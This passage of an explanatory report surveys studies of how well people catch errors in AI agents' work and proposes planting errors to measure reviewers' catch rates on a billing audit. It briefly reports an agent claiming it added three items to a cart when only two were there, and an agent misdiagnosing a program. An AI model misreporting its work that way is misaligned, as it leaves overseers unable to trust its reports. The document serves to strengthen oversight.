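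The reviewer's authority made a bigger difference. When Ali let the reviewer's recommendation stand automatically, both models replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. Ali then allowed a replacement only if a program could verify, from the reviewer's record, that the original choice broke the limit and the new one didn't. This rule preserved all 96 correct choices, and the reviewers fully repaired just as many violations as before. It also blocked some improvements, because it didn't allow the reviewer to replace a choice that stayed within the limit but scored poorly. Larger models may spoil fewer correct choices, but the rule protects correct choices from a reviewer of any size.

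The billing team can adopt a similar rule. The second model may mark a finding as disputed only if it supplies evidence that the script can check, such as the result of a logged query or a line that contradicts the claim. For the inventory program, a valid objection would have been a list of the database's tables that did not include the -v1 table. An engineer can compare that list with the diagnosis and settle the dispute in a minute.

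## Whether reviewers notice errors in an agent's work

After the script has checked the billing report's quotations, a person still has to judge the findings. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave people an AI system's finished work, with errors planted or left in some of it, and recorded which errors they noticed. In the studies that measured a rate, people missed between 35% and 61% of the errors. Clearer displays and explanations sometimes made people faster or more confident without helping them catch more errors.

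No study asked participants to review a complete inspection report. They checked web research, short programs, data analyses or single security findings, so their catch rates are only a rough guide to how well the billing team would catch errors in its 40 findings.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

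In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a running account of its steps. Even so, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Because these figures also depend on how often the agent made mistakes, they don't measure how often participants caught them. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

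One participant ordered side dishes with the pizza. The agent reported that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Anyone who checks an agent's work against the agent's own description can make the same mistake.

In the second study, participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in prose and linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. Participants could always see the full record of the agent's steps.

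| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 30 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The catch rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 answers, so the best and worst summaries differ by only six answers. Each summary was also used with different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. The ranking is a reason to test specifications further, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

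### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a sound plan can produce a wrong answer if one step fails. For example, to compare aquarium tickets, an agent should find the prices, multiply them by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of those steps would look right even if the agent had guessed one of the prices.

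Evidence can reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". An inspection report can lead readers to make the same mistake. AWS DevOps Agent followed sensible steps and quoted accurate evidence but still misdiagnosed the inventory program.

Leaving out the agent's process doesn't solve the problem. Some participants felt lost with the specification because they could not see how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

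### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

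The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. They treated 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the gap of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.85.

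| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Each interval shows which effect sizes are reasonably compatible with the data. The intervals for accuracy and speed include zero, so the new display may have made no difference to either. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

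The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a check mark whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the agent was wrong. The billing report's "quotation found" status is more reliable because a script writes it, but a column of 34 such labels could still make a reviewer too confident in the conclusions.

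Unlike reviewers of an inspection, participants in these tasks could look up the answer on the web, and many redid the task. An engineer can open the cited code, but tracing a refund through several files usually takes more than five minutes.

A better display can help people find out what an agent did. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long agent runs, eight participants answered questions about the runs in an average of 90 seconds instead of 145, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. They had to find information in the record, but did not have to judge whether the agent's work was right.

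### What successful checkers did

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how people checked an agent's code. Thirty-six participants who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

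Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a function that ignored refunds when adding up a member's charges. Only one of 12 fixed a function that was meant to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes when one ended and the next began exactly on the hour.

Confidence gave almost no warning of a miss. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had also done some checking:

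| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a specific requirement. When participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. The remaining two fixes came from other kinds of checking.

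Successful checkers usually worked out what could go wrong and chose an input that would reveal it. For the refund defect, one such input is a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the defect. In another task, a participant noticed that the example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the defect. Asking the agent to "check" its own code was weaker because the participant still didn't know which risks the agent had tested.

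Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Finding a defect creates extra work, so the longer time may be partly a result of success and not its cause. Skill probably mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

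The fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often exposed the defect. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure may also make reviewers more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

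This task is closer to an inspection than web research is, but it differs in two ways. Participants had all the requirements in writing, and the billing team may not have them. Participants were also looking for defects in code that seemed correct, while someone reviewing a finding has to consider whether the reported defect exists. In both cases, the reviewer needs a test whose result would differ if the claim were false.

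### Explanations of code

A finding usually comes with an explanation, which seems likely to help the reader judge it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, in this case about a function's result. Like a finding, it is a short claim that the reader has to check against the code. Each participant compared ten assertions, written by a language model, with the functions they described.

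Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. About 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% rejected an incorrect one that failed when the first list contained duplicates.

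Some assertions came with a plain-English comment that described the assertion exactly, too strictly, too loosely, or too strictly in some ways and too loosely in others. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments had no detectable benefit over having no comment.

Participants judged assertions less accurately with comments that were too loose, meaning they left out a condition, than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58). If they judged 65% of assertions correctly with exact comments, for example, that ratio would mean 52% with loose ones. Loose comments also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. This doesn't show that loose comments made people more confident than exact ones did, because the comparison was with no comment. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is only moderately strong (p = 0.037), since Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for the number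 of comparisons they made.

An agent might write in an inspection report that the billing service pays refunds over $500 without approval, but leave out that this happens only when a manager enters them. A reader who relies on this loose explanation could accept a false finding.

Ten more programmers solved similar problems while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an input that would make it fail, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. Participants in the main experiment spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they rejected and 97 seconds on incorrect assertions they accepted.

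### Readers who cannot check the code

A manager may have to act on the billing report without being able to read the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten marketing and sales professionals in this position. They read plain-language explanations of eight data analyses that a model had carried out with code. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. The three participants who did best at finding flaws could earn a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

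The ten participants found many valid flaws, including technical ones, but no flaw was obvious to all of them, and each participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, and most participants did not object even though they worked in marketing or sales. They noticed mistakes in what the explanation described more often than they noticed omissions. In an inspection report, a defect the agent missed would therefore be particularly hard to notice.

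Virk and Liu then gave 18 other people explanations divided into clear steps, half of them with alternative methods listed under each step. One analysis tested a single price when the task called for a range. Eight of the nine people given only steps noticed this, compared with five of the ten who had read ordinary paragraphs and four of the nine given steps and alternatives. The steps made little difference to whether people noticed the other flaws. The alternatives seemed to help on four tasks and hinder on three. With only nine or ten people per version, neither pattern is reliable.

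These readers could not examine the data or the code, so their task was harder than an engineer's. The study is a good reason not to count a manager's approval of the billing report as a check of its findings.

### The nearest test to an inspection report

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that explains security findings from a static analyser, a program that scans code using fixed rules. When the analyser reports a possible vulnerability, the agent looks up the rule, reads the relevant code and writes an explanation with links to the lines involved. It has six tools for reading and searching, and it cannot change the code or overrule the analyser. Readers can also see which files and rules it consulted.

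Twenty-four participants assessed findings with this tool and with an earlier version. In the earlier version, a model worked from the analyser's output and a short code excerpt, and could not look up the rule or read other files. The odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times as high with the newer tool. If half the fixes were correct with the earlier version, about 72% would be correct with the newer one. Participants also found the newer tool easier to use.

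There was no detectable difference in how accurately participants judged the findings or how long they took. Johnson and colleagues treat this as uninformative, not as evidence that the tools are equally good. Trust did not change either. In interviews, participants said they trusted their own reading of the code and valued the links for leading them quickly to the right lines.

The two versions differed in several ways, so the links alone may not explain the better fixes. And better fixes help only if the finding is true.

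A team shouldn't choose a report format by asking which one reviewers like. In an earlier study by the same group, 13 of 20 participants preferred explanations from a language model to those of an ordinary analyser, but they were not significantly better at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms. The fixed format sometimes led the model to explain a false alarm as if it were real. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that the way a tool presented its explanations affected how reliable people thought it was, but this doesn't show whether they caught its errors.

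### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody reviews before they enter a project. Participants answered the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Changes by people | Changes by AI |
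|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

Overall, 61.1% said they required more evidence for changes written by AI. These answers describe intentions, and comparing the two kinds of change side by side may have encouraged people to report a difference. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were less strict. One of them ran the supplied checks and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct".

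The practitioners have good reason not to treat a supplied test as proof. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or instructions meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.14% of others. Good writing is no longer a reliable sign of careful analysis either, because anyone can now generate a well-written report that follows the usual conventions (*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, 2026).

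### Which kinds of help improved detection

| What reviewers received | Task and sample | Effect on catching errors | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart, citations or specification | Web research; 12 people | Specification highest, flowchart lowest; too few answers to be sure | Specification took longest |
| Requirements linked to the agent's steps | Web research; 12 people | None: 13 of 24 caught with either display | Possibly faster; more confident about missed errors |
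| Comment explaining a claim about code | Python assertions; 86 people | No overall gain; loose comments worse than exact ones | Loose comments raised confidence compared with none |
| Explanation in clear steps | Data analysis; 9 or 10 people per version | Possible gain on one simple flaw | Fuller descriptions of the method |
| Explanation linked to code and rules | Security findings; 24 people | No detectable difference | Better fixes; easier to use |
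| A way to run tests | Short Python functions; 36 people | Most participants whose tests exposed a defect fixed it; no comparison group | Successful tasks took longer |

None of these studies shows that a summary, a list of steps or a set of citations reliably helps reviewers catch more errors. The evidence on comments is strongest because it comes from the largest experiment. Most of the other comparisons were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

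Running tests looks like the most promising way for reviewers to catch errors, but none of these studies compared reviewers who could run tests with reviewers who could not. Being able to run code was not enough by itself in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where all 36 participants could do so but still missed 61% of the silent defects.

The information reviewers are given may matter more than its layout. In Hossain and colleagues' trial of approval prompts, people stopped more harmful requests when the prompt included earlier steps and the user's original limits. By contrast, most of the displays and explanations above reorganised or restated what reviewers could already find for themselves.

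For the billing report, this suggests giving the engineer a test along with the citation. Suppose the agent claims in finding 17 that the service rounds each item in a refund separately and so pays back too much. A summary would describe the rounding, a list of steps would show which files the agent opened, and a citation would lead to line 212. A test would use a 10% refund on three 25-cent items. Rounding the 7.5-cent total gives 8 cents, while rounding each item's 2.5 cents up to 3 gives 9.

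If the service pays 9 cents, the agent was right about the code. The company's refund rules determine whether this is a defect, since they may require rounding by item. The engineer should look up the rule and write down the expected amount before running the test. Missing project context was also the most common difficulty in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, mentioned by 40.5% of the 158 people who found AI-written changes harder to approve.

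Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect. That time included writing the code with the agent and repairing it, but the functions were short and came with written requirements. Ten minutes per finding may therefore be too little for findings that span several files.

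## Measuring a team's own review and acting on the result

Published catch rates at approval prompts range from 14% to 76%, so a team can learn little from them about how well its own reviewers do. It can measure its own rate by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers notice. Airports do this on a large scale. Their X-ray systems project pictures of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer spots them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI agents and call the planted errors "canaries".

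### What to plant

A false finding planted in the report tests whether reviewers reject a wrong claim, but not whether anybody would notice a missing finding. The team also needs to plant defects in the inspected code, because omissions come to light only when somebody redoes the work, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes about AI-written legal documents.

| | False finding in the report | Defect in the code |
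|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether reviewers reject a wrong claim | Whether the agent, or a person reading the code, notices a real fault |
| Where it goes | The report that reviewers receive | A separate copy of the code, which nobody deploys |
| Example | An accurate quotation from the refund code with a wrong conclusion | A refund function that no longer checks for an earlier refund |
| Counts as caught | A reviewer rejects it and names the error | The agent or the reader reports it and names the cause |
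| Removal | Before anyone files a ticket | Delete the copy and every finding about the planted defect |

The two counts should stay separate because people who read only the report can't catch a planted defect that the agent left out.

### The procedure

For the billing audit, planting false findings takes six steps:

1. The team appoints a keeper, who does not review findings. The keeper tells the reviewers that some reports will contain plants, but not which reports or how many.
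2. The keeper writes the plants, preferably from mistakes the agent has really made, such as findings that engineers rejected in earlier audits. The quotations should be accurate so that the script labels them "quotation found" like the others. A second person confirms that each planted claim is false.
3. The keeper mixes four plants into each report of 40 findings, in random positions, and keeps the list where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it.
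4. The reviewers work as usual and record a verdict and a reason for every finding.
5. The keeper counts a plant as caught only if the reason names the planted error.
6. The keeper removes every plant before anyone files a ticket, and tells the reviewers which ones they missed.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a similar test of the checks on AI-written scientific code. The test used a copy of the software with 65 planted defects, including 11 based on objections from real analyses, and the checks stopped 64. A language model then compared the reasons for rejection with the planted defects. At one stage of the checks, 44 of 46 rejections were for the right reason. Without that comparison, a reviewer who rejects findings at random would appear to have some skill.

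The same test included 69 changes with no planted defect, to measure how often the checks raised false alarms. Most of the problems they flagged in these changes were real weaknesses. The billing team should likewise count how many true findings its reviewers reject, but look into each rejection before calling it a mistake.

For a planted defect, the keeper writes a test that fails with the defect and passes without it. The copy should have no version history, because an agent could read it and find the change.

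Every plant that reached a reviewer belongs in the total, including any that the reviewer skipped. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform built by coding agents. One of the platform's reports calculated a pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. If reviewers receive 40 plants, catch 14 and skip ten, the catch rate is 35%. Leaving out the skipped ten would raise it to 47%.

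### How much 40 plants can tell

Suppose the keeper plants 40 false findings over ten reports and reviewers catch 14. The observed rate is 35%, but another 40 plants would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For an observed share p̂ of n plants, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

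where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.35 and n = 40, z²/2n is 0.048, the term after ± is 0.155 and the divisor is 1.096. The interval therefore runs from (0.398 − 0.155) ÷ 1.096 to (0.398 + 0.155) ÷ 1.096, or from about 22% to 50%.

This estimate is precise enough to show that the reviewers miss at least half of such findings, but not to detect moderate changes. If the team reorganises its review and then catches 22 of 40 newly planted findings, the catch rate has risen 20 percentage points, from 35% to 55%. The 95% interval for that change is about −2 to +39 points, so chance could explain it. With 160 planted findings and the same 35% catch rate, the interval for the rate itself would narrow to between 28% and 43%.

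Ranking individual reviewers takes far more data. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups, took roughly 100 threats per officer. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats per officer, so a billing reviewer who has seen only eight planted cases can't be ranked.

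At a catch rate of 35%, reviewers miss most canaries, so a single miss is almost no evidence of a reviewer's state that day. This limits one use that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is to let missed canaries trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Reporting only the team's combined rate avoids much of this.

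### How planted errors mislead

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers caught 79% of the forbidden items that testers tried to smuggle through, and a larger share of the threats projected onto X-ray images. Officers who caught more of the projected threats also did better in the smuggling tests. A team's catch rate for planted errors is therefore probably higher than its rate for real ones, but still useful for comparisons.

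Some plants are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one projected image in six. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to detect, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that without this flaw, officers would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. In an inspection report, a plant can stand out in a similar way if its writing style differs from that of the real findings. The keeper can have the agent reword the plants, then ask a colleague to pick them out of a list that also contains real findings. If the colleague does much better than guessing, the plants need more work.

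Reviewers can also learn to recognize planted mistakes. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and the share that officers caught rose over four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. A software team has fewer reviewers, who talk to each other, so it should use each planted mistake only once and vary the type.

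The number of planted problems affects the result too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. When 50% of the known images showed cancerous cells rather than 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells in those images was the same. Planting problems often and giving feedback may therefore improve real review, but also cause more wrong rejections. It also makes the measured rate a poor guide to how reviewers will perform once the planting stops.

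Four plants per report is a compromise between limiting the share of false findings and finishing the measurement quickly. If four of the agent's own 40 findings are also false, 8 of the 44 findings in the report are false, or 18%. A team that runs one audit a month would need ten months to use 40 plants. An exercise with archived reports is faster, but reviewers will know that their answers have no consequences.

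The most damaging failure is a plant that gets into a real ticket. Missed plants are the most likely to get there, because a reviewer has confirmed these false findings as real. The example has 26 missed plants, and each could lead an engineer to "fix" working code. Whoever files tickets should therefore wait until the keeper has accounted for every plant by number. The keeper should also clear any notes the agent saves between investigations, since the agent could carry a planted defect into its next report.

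### Why reading more does not replace reading better

Return to the report with 40 findings, and suppose that four of them are false. An engineer who never errs reads n findings chosen at random. The chance that none of the four is among them is

C(36, n) ÷ C(40, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 20 findings this is 5.3%, and for 21 it is 4.2%. The engineer must therefore read 21 findings for a 95% chance of meeting at least one false one.

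Real reviewers also miss some of the false findings they read. If a reviewer catches each of the four false findings with probability 0.5, independently of the others, reading all 40 findings gives a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% chance of catching at least one. Even reading every finding therefore falls short of 95%.

| Reviewer | Findings read | Chance of catching at least one | False findings caught on average | Chance of catching all four |
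|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 21 | 95.8% | 2.1 | 6.5% |
| Catches half | 21 | 70.9% | 1.05 | 0.4% |
| Catches half | 40 | 93.75% | 2.0 | 6.25% |
| Catches 35% | 40 | 82.1% | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Catching at least one false finding is a modest goal, since it shows that the report contains errors but may leave three others in place. On average, the perfect reviewer who reads 21 findings catches slightly more false ones than the reviewer who reads all 40 and catches half of the false ones. Reading more helps only because the reviewer sees more false findings, so once the reviewer has seen them all, only a better way of checking can raise the number caught. A second reading by the same person probably adds little, because someone who didn't know the refund rule the first time won't know it the second time.

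### Responses to a low rate

Before changing anything, the team should sort the planted test cases that reviewers missed by position in the session, type and reviewer. If most of the misses come late in a long session, the reviewers have too much to read. The team can then remove gates that rarely stop anything, or spread the findings over several days. If the misses occur evenly throughout the session, shorter sessions are unlikely to help much.

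When reviewers miss errors in claims about the code's behaviour, those claims need tests. For *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), Weng, Wang and colleagues studied 40 open-source agent programs and identified 60 weaknesses that looked exploitable. When they ran the programs, they could trigger 38 of the weaknesses with a real model. The other 22 may still be real, because the tests used only one model and a limited number of attempts. The evidence for the 38 no longer depends on anyone's reading of the code, and an engineer can rerun the tests after the repairs. Tests can also miss faults. The operator in the study by Ferris and Bonilla, who said "I don't trust a test just because it passes," deliberately recreated faults to see whether the tests detected them.

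A second reader helps if the two readers miss different things. If each catches 14 of 40 plants and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch about 23 (40 × (1 − 0.65²)). If they catch only 16 together, the second reader has added two. To keep their judgements separate, neither should see the other's verdict. Weng and colleagues had two people label each item independently and a third settle the 604 disagreements among 17,428 judgements.

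The team should not decide by majority vote when its catch rate is low. If three readers each catch 35% of false findings, the chance that at least two catch a given one is 0.35³ + 3 × 0.35² × 0.65, or 28%, which is worse than one reader alone. Epping and colleagues observed this effect in an earlier experiment, where 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority of seven people missed even more. Testing every finding that at least one reader objects to is safer, although it also means testing more true findings.

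Agreement between readers is a poor substitute for the catch rate. Suppose four of a report's 40 findings are false, and two readers each reject a different two of them. Together they catch every error, and they agree on the other 36 findings. But their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about −0.05, meaning they agreed slightly less than expected by chance. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost all the labels are the same, as they are in a report where most findings are true.

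An automated reviewer may catch more errors than people do, but results vary widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a team combines several reviewers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the model and on how obscure the violated business rule was. One function calculated interest rates with the wrong method, but all five review runs declared the calculation correct and objected to something else.

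The billing team should therefore run any automated reviewer on the same 40 plants before relying on it. For obscure rules, somebody who knows the business still has to write down the expected result.

If nothing raises the rate enough, the team might act only on findings in the report that a test has confirmed and treat the rest as suggestions for where to look.

Whether careful reading is worthwhile depends partly on how much time an error would waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs are wrong. That calculation assumes that the check catches every error. In the billing report, 10% of findings are false and a check takes ten minutes. If checks catch 35% of false findings, they save time only when acting on a false finding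 wastes more than 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.35) = 286 minutes, or nearly five hours. Doubling the catch rate would halve that threshold.

### Whether people should go on inspecting

*The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, argues that mandatory human review of routine code changes is no longer worthwhile. It cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. It also argues that when agents write the code, people approve whatever looks plausible, so their review delays delivery without providing real assurance. The paper proposes that several independent agents review each change and that all of them must agree. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

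Mitchell and colleagues agree that people often approve agents' work without proper scrutiny, but conclude that organisations should repair human oversight. They argue that before an agent is used, nobody can list every way it might fail, and that depending on agents weakens the skills people need to notice new failures. They recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work unaided, and have no stake in approving the result. They accept that better tools are necessary, but don't expect tools alone to solve the problem.

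Neither paper tests its proposal. A large part of the disagreement depends on whether people catch errors that automated reviewers miss, and a team can measure this by giving both the same plants. Suppose the automated reviewer catches 28 of 40 and people catch 14. Those totals are compatible with very different results:

| Who caught the plant | If they notice the same errors | If they notice different errors |
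|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 | 4 |
| Only the automated reviewer | 15 | 24 |
| Only people | 1 | 10 |
| Nobody | 11 | 2 |

In the middle column, a team that ended human review would miss one more of the 40 plants, which supports *The End of Code Review*. In the last column, it would miss ten more. Forty plants are probably enough to tell these cases apart, because the 95% intervals for the share that only people catch (0.4% to 13% and 14% to 40%) don't overlap.

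Published results suggest that the answer depends on the material being reviewed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a code change was accepted and 64.2% of those they found later. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised. The files are written in ordinary prose, and no test can show whether a rule in them is necessary or out of date. But 71.9% of the changes had received no substantive review from people or AI. Both benchmarks are built from problems that people found, so neither can show what the agents noticed and people missed.

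Human reviewers may also help by catching omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes are also weak at noticing omissions. It cites an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as factual errors, but caught only a quarter to a third of either. This is a reason to test people on omissions, but not to rely on them to catch omissions.

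A planting exercise can't settle the whole dispute. The keeper can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, whereas Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about unfamiliar ones. Their claim about fading skills is also hard for a small team to test, because with 40 planted mistakes a round, a drop of ten percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. The exercise also can't resolve the question of legal accountability, which doesn't depend on catch rates.

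For the billing service, the team should have people keep reading all 40 findings until it has results like those in the middle column. People could then focus on findings that would change what customers pay, spending more than ten minutes on each. They should still review a few of the others, chosen at random and with planted findings mixed in, so the team can tell if the automated reviewer starts to miss things a person would catch.
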